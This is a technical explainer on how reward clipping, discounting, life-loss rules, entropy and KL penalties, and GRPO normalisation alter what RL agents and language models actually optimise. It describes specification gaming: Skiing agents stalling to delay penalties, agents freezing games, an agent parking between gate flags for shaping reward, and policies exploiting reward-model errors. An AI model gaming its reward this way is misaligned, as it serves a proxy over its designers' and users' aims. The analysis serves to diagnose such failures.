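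The standard agent also clipped the error in each update, but the Pop-Art agent did not. Error clipping can distort an agent's estimates if the rewards are large and random. In the Gamble from the running example, every estimate between 1 and 69 is more than 1 away from both outcomes, so both errors are clipped to the same size. A win then raises the estimate by as much as a loss lowers it, and nothing pulls it towards the true average of 35.

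### Four games, from harmless to misleading

**Pong.** Clipping changes nothing here, and the two agents scored almost the same.

Pohlen and colleagues point out that clipping makes one pin count as much as ten in Bowling. Clipping can also hide rewards that arrive late. *FRESH* (2020) notes that some of the reward in Bowling arrives at the end of the next turn, together with that turn's own reward. Clipping reduces the sum to 1, so the agent gets nothing extra for the earlier success. The unclipped agent scored 102 and the clipped agent 68, both well below the human tester.

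In Ms. Pac-Man, van Hasselt and colleagues report, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost 100 or more, with some ghosts worth 1,600. A 1,600-point ghost is therefore worth 64 pellets in the score, but clipping makes it worth the same as one pellet. The agent trained on clipped rewards showed no preference for ghosts, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt them and scored 83% more.

In Time Pilot, the agent trained on true rewards did worse than the clipped agent. It learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earned many points and took it to the next level. Clipping happened to favour ignoring the mothership and shooting at anything that moved, which was safer and earned more points in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the discount factor, because at γ = 0.99 both agents gave little weight to rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away.

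They didn't test that explanation by raising γ. Aitchison and Sweetser later trained an agent without clipping at γ = 0.999, and it scored 12,774 on Time Pilot, close to the 12,926 that Rainbow scored with clipping. Their algorithm was different, so this shows only that an agent can score well on the game without clipping.

### Skiing

In Skiing, the player steers downhill through a series of gates. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, *Skiing*, time is the only reward, and each missed gate adds five seconds. *Agent57* describes the whole reward as arriving at the end of the run. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) is more detailed, and describes the agent as losing a little at every step and receiving all the penalties for missed gates at the end. In both accounts, the agent is penalised for a missed gate only when the run is over.

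The second account explains why discounting can reward an agent for stalling. A near-optimal run takes about 500 steps, or 33 seconds, and the best possible score is −3,272, so the score is evidently in hundredths of a second. The agent therefore loses about 6.7 points per step and 500 per missed gate. Random play scores −17,098. It takes about 1,300 steps, which would account for 8,700 of the points lost, and the rest corresponds to about 17 missed gates.

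The table compares three possible runs. It assumes that an agent that stalls for 4,500 steps pays only for the time.

| Run | Score | Return at γ = 0.99 | Return at γ = 0.999 | Return at γ = 0.9998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 steps, no gates missed | −3,333 | −662 | −2,624 | −3,172 |
| 500 steps, 17 gates missed | −11,833 | −719 | −7,784 | −10,865 |
| 4,500 steps, stalling | −30,000 | −667 | −6,593 | −19,782 |

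At γ = 0.99, the perfect run still has the best return, but it is less than 1% better than the return from stalling. An agent that can ski fast but hasn't learned to pass the gates gets a higher return by stalling, because this delays the penalty. The same is true at γ = 0.999. The three returns have the same order as the scores only at γ = 0.9998.

Published results fit this pattern. Aitchison and Sweetser's agents, trained without clipping at γ = 0.999, scored about −29,974 on Skiing, almost exactly the total penalty for 4,500 steps. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* reports that its agent, C-DQN, scored −3,697 with γ at about 0.9998, better than the human tester's −4,337. Ordinary DQN scored −29,751 in the same set-up, so a high γ helps only if the learner remains stable. The C-DQN researchers had tuned their settings so that γ suited Skiing, which makes comparisons with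 more general agents unfair.

Clipping causes a different problem. It turns the reward for every step into −1, including the last step, where all the penalties for missed gates are applied. Without discounting, every 500-step run therefore returns −500, however many gates the agent misses. The best policy under clipped rewards is to reach the bottom as fast as possible. Rainbow's score of −12,958 is about what a fast run would get if it missed 19 gates. Clipping removes the penalty that made stalling attractive, so the agent scores much better than it would by stalling, but it has no reason to learn to pass the gates.

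Adding a hint to the reward can also fail. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a reward for Skiing based on the skier's horizontal distance from the two flags of the next gate. The agent learned to stop between the flags, so the researchers had to add a second reward for speed. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) trained a model to estimate how much each earlier state contributed to the final penalty. The agent trained on those estimates instead of the game's own rewards and solved Skiing in less than 1.5 billion steps.

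### Ending the run at a lost life

When a learner treats a lost life as the end of a run, it sets the value of everything afterwards to 0, which can partly compensate for a low discount factor. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step and has two spare lives, and each life lasts 500 steps. Losing the current life immediately lowers the score by 500 points. At γ = 0.99, the return over the whole game falls only from 100 to 99.996, because the lost points would have come at the end of the game, where they are heavily discounted. If the run ends with the life, the return falls from 99.3 to 0, so the agent has a strong reason to survive.

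Ending runs this way preserves the undiscounted optimum if each new life starts the same way, whatever happened before, and playing time is unlimited. The score is then the sum of a separate total for each life, so maximising each total maximises the score.

The argument fails when progress carries over from one life to the next. Suppose an agent can earn 100 points safely on its current life, or sacrifice that life to open a door to a treasure worth 500 points on the next one. Sacrificing the life earns a higher score, but an agent whose episode ends when it loses a life compares 100 with 0 and plays safe. If future rewards are negative, the agent may instead lose lives on purpose, like the Crafter agent that walked into lava.

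Aitchison and Sweetser tested their agents both with and without ending the run when a life was lost. DNA's median human-normalised score was 311% with this rule and 207% without it. But the second set-up also offered the agent more actions and repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, so the difference can't be attributed to the lost-life rule alone. They took these harder settings from the 2018 evaluation guide *Revisiting the ALE*, which they cite as best practice.

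Some games also wait for the player after each lost life. The Farama Foundation lists Breakout and Tennis among the games that freeze until the player presses the fire button. Until then, the agent gets no reward and the episode does not end. Aitchison and Sweetser found that their agents sometimes froze a game by repeating one action until time ran out. They suspected that the agent wrongly predicted a slightly negative return and stalled to delay it. They subtracted 0.25 from the normalised reward whenever the agent repeated an action more than 100 times. This penalty added another small difference between the training objective and the game score.

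### Why the training curves look healthy

A learner that receives only clipped rewards has no information about the points it is missing. Suppose an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man eats 100 pellets and two 800-point ghosts, and after more training eats 120 pellets and no ghosts. A graph of its clipped return would show an improvement from 102 to 120, even though its score fell from 4,100 to 3,000.

Predicted Q-values can also fail to warn of a falling game score, because they estimate the clipped and discounted return, which can rise at the same time. Mnih and colleagues had suggested the average predicted Q-value as a more stable measure than the average game score, since it rose smoothly during training while the score fluctuated.

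The training loss measures how well the agent's predictions match its learning targets, which come from the transformed rewards, so an agent can have a low loss while predicting the wrong quantity. A low loss can be misleading even without a transformation. In tests on Pong and Space Invaders, *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* compared DQN with residual gradient, which had a much smaller loss but learned almost nothing.

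To find the cause of a mismatch, a designer can save the raw rewards from each run and calculate the return in four ways. The table gives the results for two changes of policy, with γ = 0.99 where discounting applies. The first change replaces Route B with Route A in the running example. The second replaces a fast ski run that misses 17 gates with stalling.

| Return | Route B → Route A | Fast run → stalling |
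|---|---|---|
| Raw, undiscounted (the score) | 100 → 30 | −11,833 → −30,000 |
| Raw, discounted | 96.1 → 29.7 | −719 → −667 |
| Clipped, undiscounted | 1 → 3 | −500 → −4,500 |
| Clipped, discounted | 0.96 → 2.97 | −99.3 → −100 |

Both changes lower the score. In the running example, the return rises only when the rewards are clipped, and in Skiing it rises only when the raw rewards are discounted. The mismatch between return and score therefore comes from clipping in the running example and from discounting in Skiing.

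It also helps to record how many points clipping removes, which shows whether clipping has any effect in a given game. Episode length can reveal stalling. Totals for each life and for the whole game show whether the agent is giving up later points to protect its current life. Another useful check is to compare the predicted Q-value at the start with the transformed return that follows. If they agree but the score is poor, the problem is probably the objective, not the value estimates.

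These records are useful only if the designer looks at all of training. Van Hasselt and colleagues reported the best agent for each game, and *Agent57* reports the highest average score reached during training. Both are reasonable ways to measure what a method can achieve, but they don't show whether the score later fell.

*Agent57* also uses the score during training. It trains 32 policies with different discount factors, from 0.99 to 0.9999, and different exploration bonuses. A separate algorithm chooses which policy to run next based on the undiscounted game score. In Skiing, the algorithm quickly settled on a high discount factor, and the agent beat the human tester after 78 billion frames. An earlier agent, R2D2, also beat the human tester in Skiing with the discount factor fixed at 0.9999, but that setting made it unstable across all the games. Choosing policies by score lets the discount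 factor vary from game to game, although each policy still learns from a discounted return.

### What Atari agents use now

Clipping and discounting were both still in use in 2025, according to Castro, and *Optimistic Policy Regularization* still clipped rewards in 2026.

Three other agents still discount rewards but keep the differences between large and small ones. *Agent57* uses the transformed Bellman operator, and the 2025 version of DreamerV3 predicts returns with unevenly spaced bins. Aitchison and Sweetser's agent divides rewards by a running estimate of the returns' standard deviation. They found no advantage in clipping for their algorithm or for PPO, but suggest that Q-learning methods may need clipping more.

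How lost lives were handled in training is harder to infer from an agent's name or date, because the older DQN convention and the 2018 guide differ. Scores from agents trained with different life-loss settings aren't directly comparable.

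## Do the guarantees hold for the learning algorithms in use today?

The guarantees hold for agents that maximise expected return, but many current algorithms maximise something else. If the objective includes a bonus for randomness or a penalty for moving away from a reference model, multiplying the rewards by a constant changes the best policy. GRPO, a common algorithm for teaching language models to reason, rescales the rewards separately for each prompt, which changes how much weight each prompt gets in training. A transformation that preserves the optimal policy can still change which policy the algorithm learns.

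### The optimum and what training reaches

Larger rewards produce larger updates, as with the Atari agents. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 100, an agent may start choosing the first rewarded action almost every time before it has tried the others. In the simplest policy-gradient methods, dividing the learning rate by 100 restores the original updates.

Reward scale can also affect exploration. An agent that usually takes the action with the highest Q-value and otherwise acts at random isn't affected, because scaling doesn't change which action has the highest Q-value. But some agents choose actions with probabilities proportional to e^Q. If two actions have Q-values of 0.2 and 0, such an agent tries the second 45% of the time. After the designer multiplies the rewards by 20, it tries that action only 2% of the time, so it rarely collects the data that would correct a wrong estimate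 of the action's value.

A third difficulty is that a network may be unable to represent the optimal policy. Suppose it gives the same output for two equally common states, so it must choose the same action in both. If the return from left is 3 higher than from right in the first state, and 1 lower in the second, left is better on average. A transformation that changes these differences to 1 higher and 3 lower keeps the best action in each state, but makes right better on average. Shaping and positive scaling preserve the ordering of all policies, including those the network can represent, so they can't cause this reversal.

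Shaping can still make values harder to learn. If four states in a row have values of 1, 2, 3 and 4, a linear network can fit them exactly. Subtracting potentials of 0, 3, 0 and 3 leaves 1, −1, 3 and 1, which no straight line fits.

### An entropy bonus makes scale matter

Entropy measures how random a policy is. Some algorithms add α times the entropy to the reward so that the agent keeps exploring. For a single decision, the best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to e^(r/α), where r is the action's reward. This formula is called the softmax.

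With α = 1 and two actions whose rewards differ by 1, the agent picks the better action with probability 0.73. Multiplying the rewards by 10 raises this to 0.99995, and dividing them by 10 lowers it to 0.52. Multiplying rewards by k has the same effect as dividing α by k, so multiplying both by the same factor preserves the original policy.

In the running example with α = 1, the agent takes Route B almost every time. Dividing the rewards by 100 made clipping harmless earlier, but here it makes the agent take Route B only 50% of the time, Route A 25% and the Gamble 26%. The agent's average score falls from 100 to 66.

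In longer tasks, the softmax uses Q-values that include future entropy bonuses. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a fixed environment and a fixed α, two rewards give the same softmax policy exactly when they differ by potential-based shaping and S′-redistribution. Shaping preserves the policy because it lowers every action's Q-value in a state by the same Φ(s), which cancels when the softmax normalizes the probabilities, and S′-redistribution does so because it doesn't change any action's average reward. Positive scaling can change the softmax policy, although it preserves the ordering of policies by expected return.

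The entropy bonus can also favour longer runs. With four equally likely actions, the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39, so at α = 1 the agent gains 1.39 at each step. In a task that can end, this works like adding a positive constant to every reward, and shrinking the rewards makes the bonus larger relative to them.

### Penalties for leaving a reference model

With the penalty that developers usually apply when they train language models on human feedback, the objective is

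expected reward − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where the KL divergence measures how far the trained policy π has moved from a reference model π_ref. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate. They leave it out when a fixed rule checks the answers.

For each prompt x, the best policy gives a response y the probability

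π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β).

The objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and this distribution, so it is highest when the two are the same.

Multiplying the rewards by k is again equivalent to dividing β by k. Suppose one of two responses has a reward 1 higher than the other, and the reference model gives it 10% of the time. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives that response 23% of the time. If the rewards are multiplied by ten, this rises to 99.96%.

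Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy, because it multiplies the weights of all those responses by the same factor. The constant can differ between prompts. But adding a constant for each token can change the optimal policy, because the total added depends on the response's length.

Compressing the rewards changes the optimal policy in a way that no choice of β can undo. Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 0, 1 and 4. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives the third response 94% of the time. Taking square roots changes the rewards to 0, 1 and 2, and the figure falls to 67%. The gap between the highest and lowest rewards was four times the gap between the lower two, and is now twice that gap. Changing β rescales both gaps by the same factor, so it can't restore the original ratio.

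### Compressing reward-model scores

A reward model learns from people's comparisons of responses how to score new ones. It may be accurate on the kinds of responses people compared and wrong on others. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes how a policy can exploit such errors by shifting toward responses that score highly but are less useful to people.

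One countermeasure is to compress high scores. The designer can subtract the score of a reference response and apply the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which flattens towards 1 as x grows. A margin of 2 over the reference becomes 0.88 and a margin of 6 becomes 0.998, so raising the margin from 2 to 6 adds only about 0.12 to the reward.

The table gives the best policies for a prompt with three possible responses, one of which exploits an error in the reward model. β is 1 for the raw scores and 0.19 for the compressed ones, so the odds between the ordinary and good responses are the same in both cases.

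| Response | Margin over the reference response | Reference model | Best policy, raw scores | Best policy, compressed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 89.9% | 44% | 54% |
| Good | 2 | 10% | 36% | 45% |
| Bad but overrated | 6 | 0.1% | 20% | 0.8% |

Compression works here only because of the KL penalty. Without it, the overrated response would still be optimal, since the sigmoid keeps the scores in the same order. Compression would suppress the third response just as strongly if it were excellent, so a designer who compresses scores is assuming that very high scores are mostly mistakes.

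Compression also changes how several scores combine. Suppose one response has margins of 6 for usefulness and 0 for harmlessness, and another has 2 for both. The raw totals are 6 and 4, so the first response ranks higher. The compressed totals are 1.50 and 1.76, so the second ranks higher. A designer may want this preference for balanced responses, but it changes the objective.

### Normalising rewards during training

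On Atari, Aitchison and Sweetser used running reward normalisation, which is common with PPO, and an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01. The normalisation divides rewards by the estimated standard deviation of returns, which gives the bonus a similar relative weight in games with very different scores. But if the estimate rises from 100 to 200 points during training, the value of the bonus in game points doubles, so the optimum of the regularised objective moves even though the game hasn't changed.

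They then clipped the normalised rewards to between −5 and 5, and found that rewards very rarely exceeded these limits, especially after the first million frames. Clipping is most likely to affect rare rewards. Suppose a run gives a single reward of X with probability q, and otherwise gives nothing. The standard deviation of the returns is X√(q(1 − q)), so the normalised reward is 1/√(q(1 − q)), whatever X is. This exceeds 5 when q is below about 4%. When q is 1%, the normalised reward is about 10, and clipping halves it. The agent therefore undervalues the reward while it is still learning to reach it.

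A changing divisor can also stop shaping terms from cancelling. Suppose there is no discounting and a state has a potential of 80. If the divisor is 10 when the agent arrives, the agent gains 8. If the divisor has risen to 20 by the time the agent leaves, it loses only 4, for a net gain of 4. Freezing the divisor during each run prevents this.

Algorithms that store experience have a further problem if they store normalised rewards. Suppose an agent presses a button that gives a reward of 10 when the divisor is 10, and stores a normalised reward of 1. Later it presses a button that gives 20 when the divisor is 50, and stores 0.4. An agent learning from these records prefers the worse button. Storing raw rewards and normalising them all with the current divisor avoids this error.

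### Old experience under a new potential

Shaping with a changing potential is safe only if the amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state equals the amount added when it arrived. These amounts can differ when an algorithm learns from stored experience. In the earlier example, where a potential rises from 5 to 8, a designer who updates the stored reward for arriving but not the one for leaving adds an extra 3 to the run's undiscounted return.

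*A Unified Framework* compares several ways to avoid this. Keeping both original rewards preserves the cancellation along the original run, but the learner samples moves from many periods, so its targets still shift as the potential changes. Recalculating both rewards with the current potential gives ordinary fixed shaping at that moment. The optimal policy stays the same after each update, but the Q-values the network must learn change. A designer can also update the potential only occasionally and empty the memory each time, which discards data. The survey found no controlled study comparing these choices.

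The survey also describes a 2026 method by Müller and Kudenko that learns a potential from a vision-language model's preferences and recalculates stored rewards after each update. The claim that this preserves the optimal policy is unconfirmed in the survey, because the published description is unclear about whether both parts of each reward are recalculated with the same potential.

### GRPO and the group average

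Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt, often 8 or 16. In the usual set-up, an automatic checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (reward − group mean)/(group standard deviation).

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and the others less likely. The standard version in *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) also adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero, and includes a KL penalty.

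If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25. Subtracting it gives 0.75 for each right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.43, gives final advantages of 1.73 and −0.58.

Subtracting the group's mean reward doesn't change the objective. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1, so a push that raises every answer by the same amount cancels on average. The group mean includes the answer being judged, but *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that, compared with using the mean of the other answers, this only multiplies the advantage by (G − 1)/G for a group of G answers, which a slightly higher learning rate offsets.

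GRPO's update compares individual answers under the current policy, and subtracting the group's average reward preserves the differences between them. As noted earlier, subtracting each policy's own average does hide which policy is better. The average advantage in a GRPO group is always 0, so it can't measure progress.

### What dividing by the standard deviation optimises

If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the standard deviation of its rewards is √(p(1 − p)). For a large group, GRPO's average update is therefore

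(the direction that raises p)/√(p(1 − p)).

This is the update for maximising a function F(p) whose slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Integrating the slope gives

F(p) = 2·arcsin(√p).

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) and *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) both derive the objective that GRPO maximises, which is the average of F(p) over the prompts. Plain accuracy is the average of p.

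F rises with p, so the two objectives have the same optimum for a single prompt. They also have the same optimum if the model can learn to answer every prompt correctly, as Davis and Recht point out. Their optima can differ when improving on one prompt limits improvement on another.

Suppose a model can raise its success rate either from 0.50 to 0.60 on one prompt or from 0.05 to 0.12 on another. The first change adds more accuracy, 0.10 compared with 0.07. The table compares the two gains under different objectives. The rows for groups of 8 and 16 use Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups, without the small constant in the denominator.

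| Method | Gain from 0.50 → 0.60 | Gain from 0.05 → 0.12 | Preferred change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the mean only (p) | 0.100 | 0.070 | First |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 0.186 | 0.166 | First |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 0.195 | 0.208 | Second |
| GRPO, very large groups (2·arcsin(√p)) | 0.201 | 0.256 | Second |
| Training only on correct answers (ln p) | 0.182 | 0.875 | Second |

The group size therefore affects the objective as well as the noise in the updates. Small groups weaken the preference for hard prompts because a small group of answers to a hard prompt often contains no correct one. When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, the advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The last row is the limit for rejection sampling, which trains the model only on its correct answers and favours hard prompts even more strongly.

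Whether this preference is a fault depends on the score. Thrampoulidis and colleagues study the case where a user samples several answers and needs only one to be right. With four answers, the first change raises the chance of success by 0.04 and the second by 0.21, so the second is better by this score.

### When rewards aren't just right or wrong

Dividing by the group's standard deviation also removes the scale of each prompt's rewards. A designer who gives rewards of 0 or 100 on important prompts and 0 or 1 on the rest gets the same advantages for both, apart from the effect of the small constant. But the KL penalty isn't divided, so its weight relative to the reward varies between prompts. With rewards of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is 0.50 at a success rate of 50% and 0.22 at 5%, so that weight is less than half as large on the harder prompt.

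Small groups can even change the best policy on a single task. In a group of two, the better result gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one gets −1, regardless of the gap between them. GRPO therefore favours the option that more often gives the better result, even if its average is lower. In the running example, the Gamble beats Route A exactly half the time, so the agent has no reason to prefer it, although its average is 5 higher. If the Gamble gave 80 with a probability of 45%, its average would be 36, still higher than Route A's, but the agent would choose Route A.

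### Does the division help?

Liu and colleagues proposed a version called Dr. GRPO, which removes the division and also stops dividing each answer's update by its number of tokens. Dividing by length makes the penalty per token ten times smaller for a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens than for one of 100, so the model can reduce the per-token penalty by writing longer wrong answers. They found the same length division in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although it isn't part of PPO's stated objective.

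"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which removes GRPO's divisions by answer length and by the standard deviation of rewards. The paper reports training Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with each version and testing it on five benchmarks. With Dr. GRPO, wrong answers were much shorter and reasoning performance was maintained. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. The shorter answers probably come from removing the length division.

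*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, also recommends Dr. GRPO. It overstates how unevenly GRPO weights prompts, saying that GRPO gives most weight to those the model nearly always gets right or wrong, such as those whose answers split 7–1, and almost ignores evenly split ones. Bay and Yearick prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the size of a prompt's update is the group's standard deviation times the contrast between its right and wrong answers. For the same contrast, an even split in a group of eight still produces an update 1.5 times as large as a 7–1 split. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, it would be 2.3 times as large.

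Bay and Yearick estimated the overall effect from Llama-3.1-8B's 64 attempts at each of 215,608 mathematics problems. With very large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% receive 13.9% of the total update without division by the standard deviation and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the increase was smaller, from 14.3% to 17.0%.

In the same simulation, the success rate on the hardest quarter of the prompts reached 0.99 with division by the standard deviation and 0.88 without it. But each of the 6,000 simulated prompts had its own parameter, so improving on one never harmed another. Both methods would eventually approach a success rate of 1 on every prompt the model could sometimes answer, so the result shows a difference in learning speed. Part of that difference may come from step size. The standard deviation of these rewards is never above 0.5,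 so dividing by it at least doubles every update unless the learning rate changes too.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards helps by adapting the step size to each prompt. When a model gets a prompt nearly always right or nearly always wrong, its success rate changes smoothly enough to allow larger steps. The paper proves a better bound on learning speed with the division than without it if the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. The proof assumes that each prompt has only one correct answer and that updates for different prompts don't interfere with each other.

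On two sets of mathematics problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters did better with separate normalisation for each prompt than with either no normalisation or one common divisor. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the three methods were statistically indistinguishable.

Assuming that updates on one prompt don't affect the others removes any trade-off in accuracy between prompts, which is where GRPO's objective differs from plain accuracy. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards can therefore speed up learning when a model can improve on every prompt, but still lower its final accuracy when it can't.
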